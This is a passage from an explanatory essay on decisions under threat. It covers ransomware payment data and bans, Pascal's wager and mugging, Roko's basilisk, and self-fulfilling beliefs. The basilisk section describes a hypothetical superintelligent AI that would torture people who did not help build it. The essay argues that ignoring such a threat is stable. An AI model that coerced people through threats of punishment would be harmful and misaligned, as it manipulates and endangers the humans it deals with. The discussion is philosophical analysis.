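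Estimates of how many victims pay vary widely. TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* gives figures from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments. *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) gives a figure that the security firm GuidePoint drew from its own negotiations. DCOD's *Ransomware : moins de 10 % des victimes paient la rançon* (2026) covers victims whose decision became public.

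| Cases counted | Period | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch police and incident-response records | 2019 to start of 2023 | 25% |
| Chainalysis estimates | 2022 | 79% |
| Chainalysis estimates | 2024 | 63% |
| Chainalysis estimates | 2025 | 28% |
| Proofpoint survey, worldwide | Published July 2026 | 54% |
| GuidePoint negotiations | July–September 2026 | Under 21% |
| Decisions that became public | January–August 2026 | Just under 9% |

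Companies that pay usually have good reason to hide it, so the last figure is probably too low. The trend is more reliable than any single figure. Payments once made up over 29 percent of public decisions, and Chainalysis also reports a steep fall.

Victims seem to refuse mostly for their own reasons. In the Dutch data, those with fully recoverable backups were much less likely to pay. Voce and Morgan (2026), in *Victim decision-making during ransomware attacks*, interviewed 33 Australians, mostly about attacks unconnected with work, and found that the vast majority refused because they didn't trust the criminals. Backups also help with the problem of broken pledges, because they reduce L, and a victim with little to lose by refusing doesn't need a commitment to make her refuse.

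Lower ransom payments have not yet brought fewer attacks. The best official figures come from *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency. FinCEN counted 1,512 incidents and $1.1 billion in payments for 2023, and 1,476 incidents and about $734 million for 2024 (Paganini, 2025, *FinCEN data shows $4.5B in ransomware payments, record spike in 2023*). Payments fell by a third, but incidents fell by only 2 percent. Victims refusing to pay may not have caused the fall in payments, because it followed the disruption of two large ransomware groups (PYMNTS, *FinCEN: Ransomware Incidents and Payments Dropped in 2024 After Law Enforcement Actions*).

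Ransom payments fell by another 8 percent in 2025, to $820 million, while the number of victims rose by half, according to Chainalysis figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. Income per victim therefore fell by almost 40 percent. Part of the rise in victims may not be real, because gangs mostly publish the names of victims who haven't paid, so more refusals mean more published names. Even so, these figures don't suggest that attacks are declining.

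The likely reason is that attacks are cheap. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes how the gang CL0P used a software flaw reportedly worth a few hundred thousand dollars to steal data from more than 100 organisations in 2021. Coveware, which negotiates for victims, estimates that about a quarter of them paid and that the gang earned tens of millions of dollars. A single typical payment would have covered the cost of the flaw. CL0P has repeated the method four times since. Far fewer victims now pay in such campaigns, but a gang with costs this low can profit even if very few do.

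### Banning payment

Because paying a ransom encourages threats against other people as well as the payer, governments have considered banning payment. Italy and Colombia once outlawed ransoms for kidnapping, with little apparent effect, and Jenkins warns that such laws may lead people to negotiate in secret and make criminals of victims' families. North Carolina and Florida have barred public bodies from paying ransomware demands since 2022, according to IT-Administrator's *UK: Kein Geld mehr für Erpresser*. Australia has required companies to report ransomware payments since May 2025 but hasn't banned them.

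On December 3, 2026, the British government announced a broader ban on ransomware payments. According to the Cabinet Office's statement *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, the ban will cover the whole public sector and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations. Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils* adds that organisations that pay could face fines. Medium and large businesses may still pay, but they will have to report attacks within 72 hours and disclose any payment. The government considers a ban on all companies disproportionate. It has given no timetable for the new law.

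The ban is a form of commitment, and it will deter attackers only if they choose victims based on whether those victims can pay. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) reports that participants at a 2025 workshop doubted that attackers do this. They thought most attackers were opportunistic, and noted that British victims are probably less than a tenth of the world total. The ban may also change little, because British public bodies already rarely pay, according to a security executive quoted in ITPro's *Ransomware payments are banned in the public sector*. Gangs that consider the law could switch to private companies, which would protect hospitals but harm other victims.

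Hospitals are the hardest case because a long shutdown can harm patients. Suppose a hospital would otherwise pay, and refusing costs it five times the ransom on average. By the break-even formula, the ban leaves hospitals better off only if it cuts attacks on them by more than 80 percent. The ban could still be worthwhile with a smaller reduction if it deprived gangs of money for attacks elsewhere, but hospitals and their patients would be worse off.

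## Pascal's mugging and Roko's basilisk

A hospital deciding whether to pay a ransom can look at records of past attacks. Some threats have no such records, but their stakes are so large that even a tiny probability seems to justify acting. The best-known argument of this kind is Pascal's wager. In unfinished notes, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a person who can't tell whether God exists should bet on God anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* sets out the main version like this, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are any finite utilities.

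| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

For someone with credence p that God exists, wagering for God has an expected utility of ∞ × p + f₁ × (1 − p). This is infinite for any p above zero, while the expected utility of wagering against God is finite.

The bet doesn't affect whether God exists, so each column has the same probability in both rows, as Savage's condition requires. It affects only what the bettor receives, and Pascal assumes that God rewards people who bet on Him. Diderot objected in 1746 that an imam could make the same argument for a different God. Michael Martin went further and imagined a "perverse master" who punishes people for wagering on him and rewards those who don't (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Pascal's Wager*). If such a god has any chance of existing, the bettor needs to know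 whether the bet is more likely to bring reward or punishment, which Pascal's table doesn't show.

The philosophers Antony Duff and Alan Hájek pointed out another problem with infinite rewards. Tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God has an infinite expectation, because half of infinity is still infinity. Going out for a hamburger instead has an infinite expectation too, because the person has some chance of ending up a believer. If every act has an infinite expectation, the argument gives no reason to choose one over another.

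### A mugger with a very large number

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later developed FDT with Soares, described a version that needs no infinities. In *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger demands $5 and says he will otherwise use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. 3↑3 is 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes, and a fourth arrow makes the number vastly larger.

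The threat is almost certainly a lie, but paying still looks worthwhile unless the probability that it's true is about as small as the number of victims is large. Some standard ways of assigning probabilities don't make it that small. Under Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis's probability halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. The number 3↑↑↑↑3 has a very short description. If adding another arrow takes ten more bits, it divides the probability by about a thousand but multiplies the number of victims by far more. Yudkowsky worried that an AI that reasoned this way would hand over anything a mugger asked for. He himself wouldn't pay, but he admitted he couldn't satisfactorily explain why.

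Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replaced the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to bring back double its contents the next day. Pascal refuses because he gives the mugger only a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping a promise. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the money, but Pascal says that so large a payment is much less likely. The mugger claims to have magical powers and asks how likely he is to deliver on any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. His wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days, compared with the one he would give up, and Pascal, who values every extra day equally, hands over the wallet.

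Pascal may have erred by stating a probability before he heard the mugger's offer. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* discusses this objection, which the philosopher Peter Baumann made in 2009. Pascal had already seen that a promise of 20,000 livres was less credible than a promise of 100, and he could have applied the same reasoning to promises of happy days. This defeats the mugger only if Pascal's credence falls at least as fast as the promises grow.

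### What does paying change?

The victim in both versions should follow the windshield rule and multiply the stake by how much paying changes the probability of the outcome. It is easy in both versions to use the probability that the mugger can do what he says instead.

In Bostrom's story the two calculations give nearly the same result, because Pascal has little reason to expect a thousand quadrillion happy days if he keeps his wallet. With a threat, the results can be very different. Suppose the mugger threatens 10³⁰ people, far fewer than 3↑↑↑↑3, and the victim gives a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to their deaths if she refuses. If she considers only that probability, paying $5 appears to save ten billion lives on average. But if the probability is the same when she pays, paying saves nobody, and if it rises to 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰, paying causes a billion more deaths on average.

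The mugger says that paying will prevent the deaths, which is one reason to believe it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argues that people keep their word more often than they would by chance. Another replies that this mugger claims not to be an ordinary person. If he is telling the truth, facts about ordinary people may not apply to him, and if he is lying, he has already told an outrageous lie for money. Still, a motive for killing people if a demand fails is easier to imagine than a motive for killing them only if it succeeds, so paying is slightly more likely to prevent the deaths than to cause them.

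Paying may also make things worse. The mugger may spend the money on something harmful, perhaps even the machine he is threatening to use. Other people may hear that the trick works and try it, and each of them has some tiny chance of being able to carry out the threat. These harms matter here only if they are astronomically large. If the mugger buys a knife with the $5, the resulting harm could outweigh an expected loss of $10, but not an expected loss of ten billion lives.

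The possibilities might also cancel out. One commenter observes that typing "QWERTYUIOP" could conceivably bring disaster on some unseen world, but nobody avoids typing it, because not typing it could just as easily do the same. This is a good answer for ordinary purposes, but it is less help to someone with unbounded utility, who sees no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. With 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, a difference in probability of one in a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) still makes an overwhelming difference in expected utility, and she can't expect her credences to balance that exactly.

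Kindly, a commenter on *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging*, argues that the mugger isn't really necessary. Even before he speaks, the victim sees some minute probability that keeping her $5 will kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people, and some other minute probability that giving it away will. If her utility is unbounded, the difference between these probabilities already outweighs everything else she cares about. Since she doesn't know which is larger, she has no good reason to pay, but by her own standards she still has no good reason to ignore such tiny probabilities.

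### Refusing as a policy

People who refuse muggers often say that giving in once would mean giving in forever. On the same forum page, a commenter reasons that if he can be mugged for $5, he can be mugged for his house or for a lifetime of obedience, because the mugger only has to name a larger number. Refusing should also reduce later muggings.

Suppose, with invented figures, that someone known to pay receives 200 demands of $5 a year, and someone known to refuse receives 2. Always paying costs $1,000 a year. If each refusal carries an expected loss of E, always refusing costs 2E a year, so refusing is cheaper when E is below $500. For a single demand that doesn't affect any others, refusing is cheaper only when E is below $5. The threshold for the policy is a hundred times higher because payers receive a hundred times as many demands. This is the same break-even formula as for ransoms.

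| Expected loss from one refusal | A single demand | A policy for the year |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | Refuse | Refuse ($6 against $1,000) |
| $100 | Pay | Refuse ($200 against $1,000) |
| $10,000 | Pay | Pay ($20,000 against $1,000) |

This is useful against ordinary con artists, who might occasionally carry out a nasty threat, but it isn't enough against Yudkowsky's mugger. If refusing him adds a chance of 10⁻²⁰ that 10³⁰ people die, and each life is worth $10 million, E is $10¹⁷. Someone who met a million times as many demands after paying would have a threshold of $5 million, which is still far below E, and the mugger could always add more arrows. Another commenter replies to the man who worries about his house that no ordinary loss is of the right order of magnitude.

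The calculation assumes that paying removes the danger. Suppose instead that a mugger threatens a loss of L and carries out the threat with probability s if the victim refuses and r if she pays. The expected loss from a year of refusing is then 2sL, and from a year of paying it is 200rL + $1,000. When L is vast, the $1,000 is negligible, so refusing is better whenever s is less than 100 times r. Enormous stakes can therefore favor refusing as strongly as they favor paying. But if the mugger always keeps his word, r is zero and paying is better.

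The value of a policy of refusing also depends on whom it deters. Con artists who want $5 will look elsewhere, but someone who can simulate 3↑↑↑↑3 people presumably doesn't need the money and may not be deterred. The refuser would then meet far fewer frauds but just as many real wizards, who account for all of the astronomical loss. The commenter who recommended defiance accepts something like this, and would probably give in to a threat that was clearly unique, such as one from a mugger who had appeared out of thin air.

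If utility is unbounded, there may be no correct expected utility to calculate. For example, in an endless series of possible disasters, the first might have probability 1/2 and a loss of 4, the second probability 1/4 and a loss of 16, and so on. The expected losses are then 2, 4, 8 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. Peter de Blanc proved in 2007 that expected utility fails to converge in this way for a wide class of unbounded utility functions under priors like Solomonoff's. A victim about to give a mugger her last $5 must therefore also consider that she might later meet another mugger who makes a bigger threat, when she has nothing left to give him.

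### Three ways out and what they cost

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every way to avoid this has unwelcome consequences. In their story, a dying person has a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of swaps, each of which multiplies the number of years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

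A theory is reckless if it recommends every swap and prefers the last ticket to the first, and timid if at some point it refuses a slightly riskier ticket however much larger the prize. A theory that is neither must deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas construct the same trilemma for harms. Paying Yudkowsky's mugger is reckless, so a theory that lets the victim refuse, whatever number the mugger names, is usually timid.

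The simplest timid theory puts a bound on utility. If nothing could be worse for the victim than losing $20 billion, paying $20 is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of that loss by more than one in a billion. The policy view becomes useful again because the mugger can no longer raise the stake indefinitely. If people who pay receive a hundred times as many demands as people who refuse, he has to offer a drop in probability of more than one in ten million, and he may well be unable to make that credible.

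But a bound has strange effects near the limit. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes an immortal agent who reaches her maximum after a million years and then has no reason to do anything. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the value of helping people here could depend on what happened long ago in remote galaxies. If enough good things happened there, the world is already close to the upper bound, and rescuing hundreds of millions of people from poverty adds almost nothing. They find a lower bound even harder to accept, because another year of suffering doesn't seem any less bad when there has already been a lot of suffering.

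They also argue against timidity with a raffle that has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid theory might say that a 9.9 percent chance of saving lives could never be better than this, however many lives it saved. Suppose the raffle is changed so that it saves 10,000 lives with a 9.9 percent chance and 999 lives with a 0.1 percent chance. This is surely an improvement, since it gives up one life in an unlikely case to save 9,000 more in a case 99 times as likely. The change can be repeated, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and taking one from the smaller. After 1,000 steps, the raffle saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives with a 9.9 percent chance and otherwise nobody. If every step was an improvement, this raffle is better than the original, and the timid theory is wrong.

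The victim could instead ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. This fits how many people react to the mugger, but someone who followed the rule strictly would be easy to exploit. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives the example of a man who treats any chance of 1 in 20 or less as zero. He would accept a bet in which he wins a penny if a 20-sided die lands on any number from 1 to 19 and loses everything he owns if it lands on 20. With a much lower threshold, exploiting him would take longer but would still be possible.

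The rule's results also depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. Ten more years of happy life could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and ignoring them all would be absurd. Beckstead and Thomas repair this by ignoring only the most extreme outcomes at either end of the range, except to break ties. Their version is coherent but still very timid. The results also depend on whether the victim evaluates acts or policies. Suppose that crossing a road without looking has a one in ten million chance of killing her, and her threshold is one in a million. The rule lets her ignore the danger each time, but if she crosses this way 30,000 times, she has about a 0.3 percent chance of dying.

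The economist Robin Hanson proposed lowering the probability, an adjustment known as a leverage penalty. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of 20 quadrillion others, so anyone who seems to be in that position should start by giving it a probability of about one in 20 quadrillion. Multiplying the stake by that probability gives an expected loss of about one life, even before the victim considers that the mugger is probably lying. The penalty should grow in proportion to the stake. If it grew faster, the victim might refuse a single demand for $20 but agree to 2,000 separate demands for a penny, each with a proportionately smaller threat.

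The penalty also applies to honest claims. Stopping global warming could affect trillions of people over the coming centuries, so the penalty implies a prior of about one in trillions that humanity can do anything about it. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* considers this far too pessimistic. The justification for the penalty also fails if the universe contains infinitely many people, because then everyone might be able to affect an enormous number of others. And practically no evidence could overcome a prior of one in 3↑↑↑↑3. Even if the mugger tore open the sky to prove his powers, the victim would have to conclude that she was hallucinating.

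Anyone who wants a complete theory of rational choice has to accept one of these drawbacks, but someone facing a mugger doesn't have to choose among the three remedies, because all of them let her keep her $5.

### Roko's basilisk

Roko's basilisk replaces the mugger with an AI that doesn't exist yet. In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument on LessWrong, a community blog that Yudkowsky had founded. Roko considered a kind of superintelligent AI that Yudkowsky had proposed, which would carry out humanity's idealised wishes. He reasoned that such an AI would want people to have created it as soon as possible, so it might have committed itself to punishing anyone who had known about the risk of human extinction but had not given all their disposable income to reducing it. In the version that later spread, the AI tortures anyone who foresaw it and didn't help to build it. The argument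 is named after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just learning of the argument was supposed to put a person in danger.

Roko was arguing that nobody should build such an AI, as Rob Bensinger explained in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015). Many retellings instead describe the argument as a way to frighten people into donating. Several websites had reported that people used it to raise money, but Bensinger found no example of this.

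Yudkowsky replied angrily, calling Roko an idiot, then deleted the post and banned the topic for several years. Roko had mentioned that one person was having terrible nightmares about the idea. Outsiders inferred from the ban that LessWrong's users believed the argument, and in 2014 *Slate* called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had never thought Roko was right, but had worried that some variant might work and saw no benefit to readers in learning about it. According to LessWrong's own reference page, *Roko's basilisk*, other users broadly rejected the argument from the start. Both accounts come from the community that the critics were mocking, but neither *Slate* nor the other critics produced evidence of widespread belief apart from the ban.

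Roko's reasoning relied on theories like FDT. Suppose an early agent can read the source code of a later agent that doesn't exist yet. If she sees that it will reward her for leaving it money and harm her otherwise, she has a reason to leave the money. If the later agent follows CDT, she can see from its code that it won't harm her, since nothing it does can change what she left. But an agent that follows a theory like FDT may regard her reading of its code as another copy of its own calculation. It might then carry out the threat, because agents that would do so receive more money.

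### What the threat would need

The Roko's basilisk argument applies to real people only if the threat depends on their having thought of it, their readiness to yield makes it more likely, and the AI benefits from carrying it out.

The AI has no reason to threaten people who never think of it, because they can't respond. It has a reason to threaten someone who does think of it only if that person's expectations depend on what it will really do, as they would if the person could read its code. A person who has only read about the basilisk will imagine the same thing whether or not any future AI punishes people. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to expose themselves to such blackmail even if they tried.

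Yielding could make the threat more likely in two ways. Donations might help bring the AI into existence, and people's readiness to donate might give it a reason to make threats. But the threat could also backfire. In the original discussion, a commenter called Gerard said that threats of torture were more likely to bring the institute working on the AI a mob with pitchforks than donations. Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. A rival AI could also punish people for having helped the basilisk, like Martin's perverse master, so a frightened donor has the same trouble as the mugger's victim in telling whether yielding does more good than harm.

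The hardest requirement is that punishment should benefit the AI. Let f be the fraction of people who would help because the AI really would punish them otherwise. If each of these people is worth h to the AI and each punishment costs it k, a policy of punishing pays only when

f × h > (1 − f) × k.

Punishing someone might take very few of a superintelligent AI's resources. If one extra helper were worth the resources needed for a million punishments, f would need to be only about one in a million. But f leaves out people who would help only because they had heard a frightening story, since the AI gets their help whether or not it punishes anyone. Yudkowsky makes this point by comparing the AI to a player who wants the other side to trust him and then cheats. The AI would much rather have people believe the threat than use resources to carry it out. If nobody can tell a real threat from a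 bluff, f is zero and punishing anyone wastes resources.

### Why ignoring it is a stable answer

If people ignore the threat, the AI gains nothing by punishing them, and if the AI won't punish them, they have no reason to help. Neither side would do better by changing its policy alone. A CDT agent in the AI's position wouldn't punish because punishment can't change past donations. An EDT agent wouldn't either, because it already knows how it came to exist, so punishing would give it no evidence of a better outcome. An FDT agent might carry out threats, but only if doing so influenced people who could predict it, so it has no reason to punish people who are sure to refuse.

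An AI might also start with CDT and then rewrite itself to make threats more effectively. It would still see no gain in punishing people who had decided long before the rewrite, just as a CDT agent sees no gain in rewriting itself in Soares and Fallenstein's retro blackmail problem.

Nobody has formally proved that ignoring the threat is right. LessWrong's page recommends a general policy of refusing blackmail while accepting beneficial trades, but acknowledges that nobody knows how to define an equilibrium without blackmail. The line between a threat and an offer is also unclear. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) considers two agents who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. Someone who insists on at least $80 seems close to a blackmailer, but someone who insists on $50 doesn't, and neither does a barista who won't hand over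 a latte without $3.95.

Yudkowsky has suggested a rule that avoids drawing a sharp line. If he thinks $5 is a fair share of $10 and the other player demands $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The greedy player gets slightly less than $5 on average, so has no reason to ask for more than a fair share. An AI that threatens torture has no fair claim to anybody's income, so by the same rule the probability of giving in should be zero.

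A forum post called *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* argues that yielding could be stable too. If a future AI would benefit from punishing people, and people can work this out, their fear might make the threat real. The post considers this likely because many people find the idea deeply disturbing. But their distress helps the AI only if it leads them to help, and if that help depends on whether the AI would really punish them. So f could be zero even if the idea disturbs many people.

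Roko's argument could work only if punishing people benefited the AI, which would require a fair number of people to be able to check what the AI was going to do and be willing to give in. Its builders might instead design it to punish people whether or not it benefited. Ignoring such an AI would not be safe once it existed. But it would exist only if enough people helped build it, so a general refusal would remove the danger, and each person who gave in would make the AI slightly more likely to be built.

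## Confidence that changes the odds

In his essay *The Sentiment of Rationality*, the American philosopher William James imagines a climber in the Alps who can escape his position only by a dangerous leap. He has never made such a leap, so he has no evidence that he can. Confidence will steady his feet, but doubt will make him hesitate until he is exhausted and trembling, then jump in despair and fall. James concludes that the climber would be wise to believe what he wants to be true, because believing it helps make it true.

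The climber has to jump in any case, and nobody is threatening him or predicting what he will do. His chance of harm depends on his own credence, as it does for the driver whose frightened look attracts racketeers. James was arguing against the mathematician W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

### Matching the chance that the belief creates

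Let c be the climber's credence, when he jumps, that he will fall. In *Rational Feedback*, Reaber writes the chance of such an event as a function of that credence, f(c). For a fixed risk such as a storm, f(c) is the same for every c. If f(c) varies with c, the agent's belief affects its own chance of being true, which Reaber calls rational feedback.

He argues that a rational agent's credence must be a fixed point of f, so c = f(c). He assumes that the agent knows f and her exact credence, and knows that the moment when that credence counts has arrived. It would be irrational, for example, for the climber to be 60 percent confident that he will fall while knowing that this confidence gives him a 40 percent chance of falling.

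The formal version uses David Lewis's Principal Principle, which says roughly that someone who knows the chance of an event should have a credence equal to that chance. P represents the climber's credences as he jumps, so P(fall) = c. He is certain that his credence is c, so conditioning on it changes nothing, and P(fall) = P(fall | my credence is c). He also knows f, so he knows that the chance of falling is f(c). By the Principal Principle, his credence in falling given that chance must be f(c), so c = f(c).

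What this requires of him depends on f. The last column of the table shows what happens if he starts with a credence of 0.6, works out his chance of falling, adopts that as his new credence and repeats.

| Chance of falling, f(c) | Fixed points | Revisions from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 + 0.5c | 0.2 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.25, … toward 0.2 |
| 3c² − 2c³ | 0, 1/2 and 1 | 0.65, 0.72, 0.80, 0.90, … toward 1 |
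| 0.9 if c ≤ 0.5; 0.1 if c > 0.5 | None | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, … |

With the first function, a climber who is sure of success has a 0.1 chance of falling, and one who is sure he will fall has a 0.6 chance. Solving c = 0.1 + 0.5c gives c = 0.2, and each revision halves his distance from that value. Certainty of success would make him safer, but it would be a mistake, because he knows he would still have a 0.1 chance of falling.

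With the second function, fear and confidence are both self-fulfilling. The equation c = 3c² − 2c³ rearranges to c(1 − c)(1 − 2c) = 0, so the fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. The fixed point at 1/2 is unstable, because near it f changes 1.5 times as fast as c. A climber who starts at 0.6 and keeps revising ends up certain that he will fall, and one who starts at 0.4 ends up certain that he won't.

The third function makes his belief self-defeating. In this case, a guide who can read his mind lends him a rope only if he thinks he will probably fall. His chance of falling is 0.9 without the rope and 0.1 with it. Any credence of 0.5 or less that he will fall is therefore too low, and any credence above 0.5 is too high.

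### Can there be no right answer?

If f is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps, it has a fixed point. The difference f(c) − c can't be negative at c = 0, because no chance is below 0, and it can't be positive at c = 1, because no chance is above 1. Since the difference is also continuous, it must equal zero at some c from 0 to 1, and there f(c) = c. The guide's function has no fixed point only because it jumps from 0.9 to 0.1 at 0.5. The economist Herbert Simon applied the same argument to published election forecasts in 1954.

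Reaber adapts Simon's idea to private beliefs. No real guide could distinguish a climber whose credence in falling is 0.499 from one whose credence is 0.501. Suppose the guide never lends the rope to climbers with a credence below 0.4, always lends it to those above 0.6, and lends it with steadily rising probability in between. At 0.5 he lends it half the time, which makes the chance of falling 0.5, so the climber's credence is a fixed point. The climber has to calculate this point, because repeatedly revising his credence to match the resulting chance of falling takes him away from it. Starting at 0.51, he would go to 0.46, then 0.66, and then alternate between 0.1 and 0.9.

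This argument works only if the climber is sure that the guide's reading is inexact. Reaber also considers whether people's imperfect knowledge of their own minds could help. A climber with a credence of 0.5 might be unable to tell whether it is slightly above 0.5. If he thinks it equally likely that it is or isn't, he expects the sharp-eyed guide to leave him with either a 0.9 or a 0.1 chance of falling. These average 0.5, which matches his credence. But he can't make himself uncertain in exactly this way.

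Continuity also gives less protection when the danger depends on credences at two times. Suppose the chance of a fall is the difference between the climber's credence this morning and his credence at noon. If he keeps the same credence all day, the difference is zero, so zero is the only credence he can rationally keep. But if his morning credence is zero, the chance equals his noon credence. If he foresees in the morning that his credence will rise to 0.3 by noon, he should expect a 0.3 chance of falling, so a morning credence of zero is wrong.

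Another of Reaber's examples, A Guessing Game, doesn't need a mind reader. Someone will ask the agent whether her credence in A at a certain earlier moment was more likely above one half than not. The chance of A will be about 0.1 if she says it was and about 0.9 if she says it wasn't. She plans to answer honestly, so she can foresee that settling on a low credence will make A likely and settling on a high one will make it unlikely. Her only hope of matching her credence to the chance is to stay close to one half until the moment has passed, then shift to 0.9 or 0.1 once she knows what she will say. But she may have no obvious reason to shift, and Reaber worries that the game leaves people like us with nothing rational to believe.

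Reaber rejects the suggestion that an agent without a fixed point should get as close to one as she can, arguing that it is irrational to hold a credence that one knows to be wrong, even if the error is small. For the climber with the sharp-eyed guide, the closest credence is exactly 0.5, which is 0.4 away from the chance. In some cases there is no closest credence. If f(0) is 1/2 and f(c) is c/2 for any other c, then any credence above zero is further from the chance than a smaller positive one, but zero itself is off by 1/2.

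Reaber finds it intuitively obvious that there must always be something rational to believe, though he finds no argument that proves it. Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, accept that sometimes there isn't. In their example, Alice will certainly be promoted if her credence in her promotion is below 1/2, and certainly won't be if it is 1/2 or more. They compare her to Betsy, who faces two buttons that can sense her preferences. Whichever one she prefers will pay her $50, and the other will pay $100. They don't count it against a theory of rationality that the world can put Alice and Betsy in such positions. Someone who already accepts that Death in Damascus may have no rational choice has little reason to insist that there is always a rational belief.

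### Which fixed point to adopt

When f has several fixed points, the rule c = f(c) doesn't determine which one to adopt. The usual Bayesian rule for learning, updating earlier credences on new evidence, doesn't settle it either. Before the climber learns that he will have to jump, his credence that he would fall if he had to jump already depends on how confident he expects to be. He would therefore need to know what credence he will end up with before he could use the rule to reach it.

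Reaber reads the philosopher David Velleman as committed to something close to the view that the agent may simply choose. The climber could make himself confident without first finding evidence that he will succeed, because his confidence will make success likely. Velleman's critics, including Rae Langton and Kieran Setiya, insist that a rational belief must be a response to evidence. Velleman answers that this is a prejudice people acquire by generalising from ordinary cases, in which believing something doesn't affect whether it is true.

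Reaber gives two reasons for siding with Velleman, though he considers neither decisive. First, an agent who hasn't reached a fixed point when her credence starts to count will be irrational unless she moves to one, so one would hope rationality permits her to move. Second, it is hard to see what the critics' rule would achieve. Rules about evidence normally help people form accurate beliefs, but a climber who jumps straight to a fixed point ends up with a credence that exactly matches the chance.

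Something similar may happen whenever people make up their minds. A woman who decides to go to the cinema tonight comes to believe that she will go. She forms the belief as she decides, so it is awkward to describe the belief as a response to evidence from the decision. Velleman treats intentions as a kind of belief.

In Reaber's King's Advisor, the king of Mars holds the agent captive. Each morning she studies a prisoner's case history. The king then learns her credence that the prisoner will be executed, either through the court mind reader or by asking her, and has the prisoner executed with a chance equal to that credence. Here f(c) = c, so every credence from 0 to 1 is a fixed point.

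At first the advisor probably couldn't make her credence match what she wants to happen to the prisoner. But after many days, she might come to think of herself as deciding each prisoner's fate. Reaber compares her to someone who presses 7 on the remote and so comes to believe he will be watching channel seven. Everybody considers that belief rational because an action comes between the decision and the belief. But if the king asks the advisor for her credence, her answer is an action too. It is unclear why the difference between the two cases should matter, and Reaber leaves the question open.

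The critics' demand for evidence is hard to meet in this case. The file describes what the prisoner did, but its only bearing on whether he will die is through her reaction to it. She might have evidence about how she usually reacts, such as a long record of becoming confident that thieves will live. That evidence would help her predict her credence before she opens the file, but it wouldn't give her a reason to follow the pattern.

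### Accuracy and survival

One might choose among fixed points by asking which is likely to be most accurate. A common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, squares the distance between the credence and the truth, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. At a fixed point, the event happens with chance c, so the expected score is

c(1 − c)² + (1 − c)c² = c(1 − c).

For the climber with three fixed points, the expected inaccuracy is 0.25 at 1/2 and zero at 0 and 1. In general, the fixed points farthest from 1/2 are the most accurate. Reaber finds it implausible that rationality requires such extreme credences. But a measure that penalizes confident errors heavily enough to avoid this result would also favor a credence of 1/2 in an event whose chance the agent knows to be 0.99.

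Marxen's basketball example in *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future* makes the accuracy argument look worse. Markelle is about to shoot and knows she has about a 30 percent chance of scoring, which optimism would barely improve. But if she becomes sure that she will miss, she changes her technique and does miss. Her credence that she will miss therefore has fixed points at roughly 0.7 and at 1. Her expected inaccuracy is 0.21 at 0.7 and zero at 1, so if she cared only about accuracy, she would convince herself that she was going to miss.

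Markelle's record clearly supports a probability of 0.7, and most people would think her irrational if she adopted 1 for the sake of accuracy. This supports Velleman's critics when there is a record, but James's climber has never made such a leap, so he has no comparable record to ignore.

The climber can instead choose his belief based on what he wants to happen. If his fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1, accuracy rules out 1/2 but doesn't settle whether he should adopt 0 or 1. He will certainly survive at 0 and certainly fall at 1, so he has an overwhelming practical reason to adopt 0. This is James's advice, and the climber loses no accuracy by following it.

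He may still be unable to follow it. If he starts with a credence of 0.6 that he will fall and keeps revising it to match the chance, he ends up certain that he will fall. To reach 0, he must cross 1/2 in a single revision, which Velleman would permit but his critics would not. A climber with more time could gain confidence by practicing on an easier jump, which would give him evidence that even the critics would accept.

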